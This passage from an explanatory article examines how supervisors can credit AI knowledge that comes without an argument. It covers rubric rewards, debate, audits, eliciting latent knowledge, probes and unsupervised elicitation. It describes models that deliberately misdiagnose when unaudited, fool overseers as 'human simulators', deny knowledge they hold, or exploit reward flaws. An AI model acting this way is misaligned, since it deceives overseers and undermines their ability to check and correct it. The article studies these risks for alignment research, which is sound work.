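| Accepted mathematics answer | 42% | 50% | 57% | 218 : 152 |
| High-scoring mathematics answer | 50% | 61% | 65% | 230 : 183 |

The full model did better, but by much less than 4.4 to 1. The two models often made equally good choices even when they picked different texts. A small gap in AUC can still matter if the best candidates are close together. The gap was smaller for accepted mathematics answers than for votes on mathematics answers, but choosing by the criteria led to a larger loss.

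### Rubrics as rewards

These differences matter for training because developers also use stated criteria as rewards. They write a rubric, have a judge model score each response on every criterion, and reward the model for the total. With weights wᵢ and scores sᵢ, the reward is:

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

A rubric lists in advance the considerations that count. Suppose readers prefer story A to story B 70% of the time, but A scores 0.5 on the rubric and B scores 0.8. Training on the rubric scores will favour B, even if the judge applies every criterion perfectly. This is an articulation penalty with the acceptable reasons fixed beforehand.

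Qualities left out of the criteria may also get worse. A story has limited space, so a writer who earns points only for plot twists has reason to cut other material to fit more of them. Spangher and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that optimising an incomplete objective can leave people worse off than not optimising at all.

To look for such an effect, Spangher and colleagues generated texts with three language models under six sets of instructions and mixed them with human-written texts. The criteria model and the full model each ranked the texts. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria model ranked first a scene between a master and an apprentice, with plenty of dialogue, rising stakes and a payoff. The full model ranked first a first-person account with no dialogue. Each model ranked the other's top text around tenth out of 22.

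If choosing by stated criteria sacrifices unstated qualities, the top texts by those criteria should place lower in the full model's ranking than the full model's top texts place in the criteria-based ranking. In the main text, the full model's top texts were at about the 70th percentile of the criteria-based ranking, while the top texts by the criteria were only at about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking. But the appendix gives the 71st and 69th percentiles after excluding texts by a generator closely related to the full model. For mathematics answers, the difference was small and went the other way.

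This experiment therefore gives little support to the paper's conclusion that stating a preference moves choices away from its unstated part. The researchers can't yet say whether the remaining difference comes from the coarse scoring of the criteria, and they didn't train a model on either reward. Another result in the same appendix fits poorly with the idea that rubrics favour formulaic machine writing. In the larger set of story prompts, the story that scored highest on the criteria was written by a person 74% of the time, compared with 55% for the full model's top choice. Nobody rated the generated stories, so these figures don't show which model chose better.

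A developer could instead train a reward model directly on people's choices, so it could learn qualities nobody had listed. This takes many judgements, which become more expensive as tasks get longer. The reward model may also learn the wrong things, such as the effect of timing on story upvotes. A rubric at least lets people see what they are rewarding. Spangher and colleagues recommend measuring the gap before choosing, since rubrics are probably enough where it is small, but people may need to stay involved where it is large and training can't close it.

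### What a debater could add

The study is about preferences, so readers' upvotes settle whether a story was popular. A diagnosis is a matter of fact, and a doctor's approval doesn't settle whether a patient has A. The hospital could still measure a similar gap on its old cases by checking both its model and written criteria against the diagnoses that later proved correct.

A fixed list of criteria is also more limited than a debate, because a debater can look for reasons that apply only to the case at hand. When the researchers tried "this joke is overused" as a criterion, the judge read one joke at a time and applied it to 99% of them. A debater could quote earlier versions of the joke for the judge to compare it with.

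Another experiment suggests how much descriptions of individual stories could convey. Spangher and colleagues had a language model describe each story in about 60 words, without seeing the votes or the criteria, and then trained a new model on the descriptions alone. With all the available data, the new model reached an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.802 for one trained on the stories and 0.665 for the stated criteria. The descriptions thus recovered about 77% of the gap between the criteria and the stories. In a smaller run, rewriting the descriptions as plot summaries without evaluative language made almost no difference.

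This is encouraging for debate, since a debater could easily give the judge 60 words about a story. But the new model had learned from tens of thousands of votes which kinds of description go with popular stories. A judge without that experience might not know what to conclude from the same description. Likewise, the hospital's model could list every relevant fact about a patient, and the doctor still might not see that together they point to A.

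Attempts to supply the missing reasons have been less successful. A strong language model examined texts where the full model predicted better than the criteria did, explained what the criteria had missed, and helped produce 16 or 17 new criteria per task. The new criteria improved predictions no more than criteria written from a random split of the texts.

In an earlier experiment, the researchers trained a model to write reasons about each story so that a judge could tell from them whether readers had liked it. The judge's accuracy rose from 48% to 56.2% on 500 new stories. This is the closest of their experiments to argument-based oversight, but the model was small and had no opponent.

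Researchers could test debate on pairs of stories, one popular and one not. Two models would argue over which story readers preferred, and a judge who hadn't seen the votes would decide. The stated criteria get about 67% of such pairs right, and the full model about 79%. If debate brought the judge close to 79%, much of the gap would come from relying on a fixed list of criteria. If the judge stayed near 67% even with strong debaters, that would suggest the full model had learned something the debaters couldn't explain.

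## Giving credit to correct answers that come without an argument

If a model has learned something that debaters cannot explain, a judge may still have good reason to accept its answer. The model may have been right about similar questions before, or its answer may pass tests that a false one would probably fail. Researchers are also trying to read beliefs directly from models and to turn what models learn into notes that people can inspect. With each method, the judge has to trust something other than an argument.

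### A record of past answers

Suppose the hospital's model cannot explain diagnosis A but can show that its unexplained diagnoses of similar patients were right 92% of the time. A good record can justify a lot of trust. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a hypothetical world that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. People there train a model on a few hundred days of observations, and it accurately predicts the planets' positions many days ahead. They can rely on its prediction for tomorrow without knowing why the model works, because the planets keep moving as they did before.

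The doctor first needs to know which patients the 92% covers. With invented figures, the record might look like this:

| Patients | Number | Model was right |
|---|---|---|
| Model agreed with the textbook | 900 | 855 (95%) |
| Model disagreed with the textbook | 100 | 65 (65%) |
| All | 1,000 | 920 (92%) |

The model disagrees with the textbook about the new patient, so the doctor should put the chance of A at about 65%, not 92%. With only 100 such cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 55% and 74%. A is still the more likely diagnosis, because the textbook's diagnosis was right for at most 35 of those patients.

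A debater could also choose which patients count as similar. If the model is really right 65% of the time, and the debater can pick from 20 groups of 25 patients, the model will usually have been right for at least 80% of the patients in the best group, just by luck. The hospital should therefore define the groups before anyone sees the results. It should also keep the record, and enter each diagnosis before it learns the outcome. Barnes thought that debaters could not defend a heuristic because they would have to remember how it performed on each example, and with this record they don't have to.

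Track records might even help with long arguments. Barnes and Christiano note that an honest debater may know from experience that its opponent would have found a flaw if there were one, but have no way to convey this to the judge. Experimenters could plant errors in similar arguments and count how many the opponent finds. If it finds 92% of them but finds no error in the disputed argument, a judge who initially thought an error was 50% likely should lower that estimate to about 7%. However, planted errors may be much easier to find than the error in an obfuscated argument.

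A record is less useful when the new case differs from the old ones. Suppose the other 35 patients in the example all had B, and that the ratio of A to B at a second hospital is a quarter of what it was at the first. Even if each disease has the same signs there, the chance that the model is right about such a patient falls from 65% to about 32%. The conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, a regular environment and clear feedback, apply here too.

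Supervisors may also need the most help with questions that have no checked examples. Christiano describes a model that predicts what a person called Alice will say next. Anyone can compare its predictions with what she says, but nobody can check a claim about what she is thinking, even if the model relies on an accurate picture of her thoughts.

A model might also answer differently when it does not expect a check. To guard against this, the hospital could choose patients at random after the model has answered and give them an expensive definitive test. If the model deliberately misdiagnosed 5% of patients and could not predict the audits, 59 audits would have a 95% chance of including at least one such case, though the hospital would still have to distinguish it from an honest mistake. If the model deliberately misdiagnosed one patient in 10,000, 59 audits would almost certainly include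 no such case.

### Tests that a false answer would probably fail

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes accepting a claim once it has passed enough checks, whether or not anyone understands how the model reached it. For example, a person can check a model's product of two matrices (tables of numbers) by picking a random list of 0s and 1s, multiplying it by the claimed product and, separately, by the two original matrices in turn, and comparing the results. If the product is wrong, each check exposes the error at least half of the time, so a wrong product survives five checks with a probability of at most 1/32, about 3%.

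The method keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at 1. After each passed check, the person divides the total by q, the highest chance that a false claim would pass. If any check fails, the person rejects the claim. To limit the chance of accepting a false claim to δ, the person accepts only when the total reaches 1/δ. If δ is 5%, the threshold is 20, and five passed matrix checks bring the total to 32.

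People also make mistakes when they carry out checks. If c is the lowest chance that a person does a check correctly, the method replaces q with:

1 − c × (1 − q)

This guarantee holds for each claim separately, whatever the model replies, whereas one based on a past record holds only on average and only if the old cases represent the new ones. But someone has to justify q and c for each task, and the paper includes no test of how reliably people perform the checks.

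Some claims also need too many random checks. Suppose a conference organiser wants to know whether a schedule satisfies 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. If the schedule violates only one, a random check picks that requirement 1% of the time. With c at 0.9, the organiser needs more than 300 passed checks to reach the threshold of 20. Checking every requirement twice would take only 200 checks and, if the organiser's mistakes were independent, would miss a conflict at most 1% of the time. Random checks are much better suited to claims that fail in many places when they are false, as stable arguments do.

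The paper also reports simulations in which one model answered hard multiple-choice questions and another questioned it before accepting or rejecting the answer. The results give estimates of t, the chance that a judge accepts a true answer, and f, the chance that it accepts a false one. An answer counts as accepted here only if the first model never changed it.

| Questions | Answering model | Checking model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
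|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% |

On the harder exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as readily as right ones, although the difference could be due to chance. The checking models could ask any questions and did not use the threshold rule, so the results provide little evidence about prescribed tests. But they suggest that questioning a model without such tests becomes unreliable when the checker doesn't know enough to judge the replies.

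If diagnosis A has a consequence that the doctor can observe, the hospital could test for it. Suppose a blood test two days later is positive for 95% of patients with A and 10% of patients without it, and the doctor accepts A only if the result is positive. By the earlier formula, answering A then earns 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695, which is more than the 0.59 for B without an opponent. The articulation penalty disappears, although nobody has explained why the model suspected A. This works only if such a test exists and the patient can wait for it.

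### Reading the belief inside a model

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after a sequence of actions. A plan might swap the diamond for a fake without people watching the video noticing. The predictor would have to take the swap into account to forecast the video correctly, so in that sense it knows the diamond is gone.

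The developers add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on simple situations where people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. One is a "direct translator", which puts the information in the predictor's calculations into human terms. The other is a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the video. They disagree only when the video fools people, and then the human simulator gives the wrong answer. If the people who label the training data make mistakes, the human simulator does better in training because it makes the same mistakes.

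In the hospital, a direct translator would report A, and a human simulator would report the diagnosis a doctor would reach from the file, which is B. The reporter doesn't have to give reasons, so in principle it could report knowledge that no argument supports. Unlike the vault's owners, the hospital knows how its old cases turned out, so it can include patients whose doctors were wrong. A human simulator would get those cases wrong too.

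Christiano and colleagues look for ways to get the same advantage without known outcomes. For instance, one person could operate the vault and try to fool the others, then label what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera software, and the operator exploits one while the people watching think only of others. Training on the operator's labels would then penalize a reporter that copies the people watching. But the reporter could instead imitate a more thorough person who checks for all hundred, and it would still miss an attack that no human would understand.

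Debate could improve human understanding, but Christiano and colleagues argue that this isn't enough even if debate works as well as anyone could hope. A network may learn something from data with far less compute than it takes to find an explanation people can understand. They compare a future version of AlphaFold with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does, which could take much more compute to train. If developers don't have enough compute for the second model, the reporter may learn to give whatever answer is supported by the best explanation they can produce, which in the hospital example could again be B.

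These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails, so their examples do not show how often training would produce a human simulator. Experiments give some reason for hope. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work in which simple probes recovered the right answers from the activations of models trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. But earlier experiments found that probes often fail on tasks they were not trained on.

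*MechELK* (2026) locates the internal features that seem to carry a piece of knowledge, intervenes on them to rule out coincidental correlations, and then uses them to bring out the knowledge without retraining the model. It identified hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. The hospital would also need to know how often such a method raises a false alarm. Suppose the model gives 100 wrong and 900 right answers, and the method flags 78% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. It would flag 168 answers, fewer than half of them wrong.

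Models sometimes withhold knowledge they could state. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to reveal the secret was to write the opening of the model's reply and let the model continue. This could help get the diagnosis from a model that has learned to offer B but still believes A, since naming A takes one word, but it would not produce the missing reasons.

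*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use hidden knowledge during training. The developers train a model under oversight of varying quality and tell it how good the oversight is each time. When they use the model, they ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. The model has to extrapolate, because no ideal evaluator takes part in the training. It might report what it knows, or it might only imitate a more careful evaluator, such as a doctor who has read the textbook more closely.

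### Training on weak labels or none

In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from labels given by a weaker model or by people. Developers hope the strong model will infer what the labels are meant to capture and use its own knowledge to do better than its teacher. This is plausible if the teacher's mistakes are scattered. But if doctors choose B for every patient like the one in the example, the model can learn that habit as easily as it learns the disease. *Trust Functions* (2026) therefore proposes learning when to trust the weak teacher.

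Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do without a teacher. Their method looks for a set of labels that the model finds coherent:

1. It gives a few examples, such as eight, random labels.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label the model considers most likely, given all the others.
3. It corrects any contradictions, such as two different answers to one question that are both marked true.
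4. It keeps the new label if the whole set improves. Sometimes it keeps one that makes the set worse, but less and less often as the search goes on.

The score for a set of labels is U = α × P − I. P measures how well the model can predict each label from the rest, I is the number of contradictions, and α sets their relative weight. Without the penalty for contradictions, the method could get a high score by labelling every answer true. When the search ends, the developers train the model on the resulting labels.

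In one test that closely resembles the hospital's problem, the model read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to say which the man had written. People were right 60% of the time, so they could hardly have judged an argument about the answer. A model trained with the method was right 80% of the time, as often as one trained on the correct answers. A model given examples labelled by people did worse, as expected, since only 53.8% of those labels were right.

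Wen, Ankner and colleagues also tested the method on a task they expected it to fail, in which a poem counted as better if it mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance. It finds a concept that comes naturally to the model, which may not be the one the developers want. In the hospital, the most coherent set of labels might be the one that matches what the textbook would say.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual tests make such methods look better than they are. In those tests, no other feature stands out more than truth does, true and false examples are balanced, and every question has a definite answer the model can give. They built datasets without these properties and found that no method did reliably well on any of the three problems, including methods that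 train the model on easy questions in the hope that it will generalise to hard ones. Combining methods helped only partly. The hospital could easily face all three problems, since a match with the textbook stands out, A may be rare, and some files do not settle the diagnosis.

### Turning what a model learned into notes

Christiano's proposal for "learning the prior" would put the knowledge into a form that people can read. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains it with a training set of dog photographs in which every husky is standing on snow. A network might learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky" and would then fail on huskies standing on grass. A person would find it more plausible that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

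The method searches for a set of written notes, z, that people find plausible and that lead them to the right labels. For photographs xᵢ with known labels yᵢ, it maximises:

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

Prior(z) is how plausible people find the notes, and P is the probability that people give the right label after reading them. The search needs far more of these judgements than people could provide, so models learn to imitate them. People then use the best notes to label new photographs, and another model learns from those labels.

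This could credit a correct but surprising pattern. Suppose the doctor gives notes based on the textbook a log prior of −5, and stranger notes that point to A a log prior of −20. On the hospital's old cases, the textbook notes score −600 and the stranger ones score −500. Adding the priors gives totals of −605 and −520, so the stranger notes win. The doctor has to understand the notes well enough to apply them, but doesn't need to know why the pattern holds.

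The main difficulty is that notes may not be able to hold everything a network has learned. Describing a dog breed is harder than showing examples of it, and instructions for predicting how proteins fold might be too long to be usable. For knowledge too extensive for one person to read, Christiano suggests that models could debate what the notes imply about a particular case. Another option is to include a network in the notes and label its internal parts. If the labels were right, people could use a "fluffy coat" detector without knowing how it works. Christiano and colleagues add that the notes that predict best might not use familiar concepts such as "diamond", in which case people could not use them to answer the questions they care about.

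In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Caleb Biddulph and colleagues tested a simpler way to store learning in words. One model carries out a task, and a second model reads the results and rewrites the first model's instructions to earn more reward. The instructions often stated plainly what the model had learned, including how to exploit flaws in the reward, and the researchers could delete the parts describing these exploits. But in two of the three settings, no set of instructions earned as much reward as ordinary reinforcement learning. This may be because some strategies are hard to put into words, or because the search missed better instructions. Showing the second model examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning narrowed the gap.

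Readable instructions can also work in ways a reader does not expect. In one setting, the researchers deleted an instruction to agree with certain users' delusions but left a list of recommended jargon, including "Quantum" and "RFID". The jargon alone still tended to make the model agree. Learning the prior partly avoids this problem, because the notes are judged only by the predictions people make from them.

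ARC has also studied heuristic arguments, which a computer could use as explanations of a network's behaviour even if no person understood them. Such an argument uses the network's structure to estimate what it will do, and treats two quantities as unrelated until someone shows a connection. Suppose the hospital's model answers A when two internal signals are both active, and each is active for 10% of patients. If the signals were unrelated, the model would answer A for 1% of patients. If it answers A for 6%, the explanation is incomplete until it includes what connects the signals.

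Given a good explanation of why the model was right about old patients, a computer could check whether the same mechanism produced its answer for the new one. If it did, the doctor would have a better reason to rely on the model's record with old patients. If it didn't, the computer could raise an alarm. The doctor would have to trust that the explanation captured the reasons that mattered. ARC presented this as a line of research, not a finished method.

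### A safeguard or a cost

Some people would keep the articulation penalty even if they could remove it. They think a supervisor's job is to reject what it cannot check. A judge who accepts "I can't explain it, but I'm sure" gives a mistaken or dishonest model an easy way to win. Records and probes don't fully solve this, because a capable model might learn to behave well on whatever the supervisor measures.

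People can reject an AI's design for a particle accelerator if nobody can follow the physics, but Christiano thinks that always rejecting such advice would rule out much of what AI could achieve. He compares relying only on checkable facts to running a company entirely on easily measured tests. The company would end up with code that was impossible to maintain, and would use up its customers' goodwill. AI systems that used knowledge nobody could check might then gain resources and influence at the expense of people who refused to use it. This would be dangerous if those systems pursued long-term goals that conflicted with people's interests.

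Refusing to credit knowledge also doesn't stop a model from using it. The vault's AI could choose a plan because it knows the camera will fail, and still answer every question as a person watching the video would. Christiano suggests that a model rewarded for plausible answers may learn to predict which answer its trainers would like best. Barnes and Christiano therefore want a model to disclose the consequences that led it to recommend a plan. Otherwise, the supervisor may know less about the plan than the model does.

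Those who favour refusal can best reply by applying the same rule to actions, so that a model may carry out only plans whose effects people can check. Competition need not prevent this, because governments can impose rules on every developer, as they require all drug companies to test their products. Their opponents' best answer is that such rules would have to hold everywhere for a long time, and that a plan can pass every check people know how to make and still do harm.

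A supervisor deciding whether to act has strong reason to refuse an answer that comes without an argument, but that does not justify a reward that trains the model to answer B. Even the strictest doctor in the earlier example trained the model to offer B and never heard about A. The hospital could instead reward the model for stating accurate probabilities, scored on randomly audited patients, and leave the doctor's verdict out of that reward. The doctor would then see that the model gives A a higher probability but can argue only for B, and could still insist on a further test before treating A. The solver and translator method similarly separates the reward for accuracy from the supervisor's verdict.

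This compromise does not work for questions that nobody can ever audit. For those, the supervisor would need probes or other methods that are reliable without known answers, and Canavan and colleagues' results suggest that current methods are not reliable under that condition.
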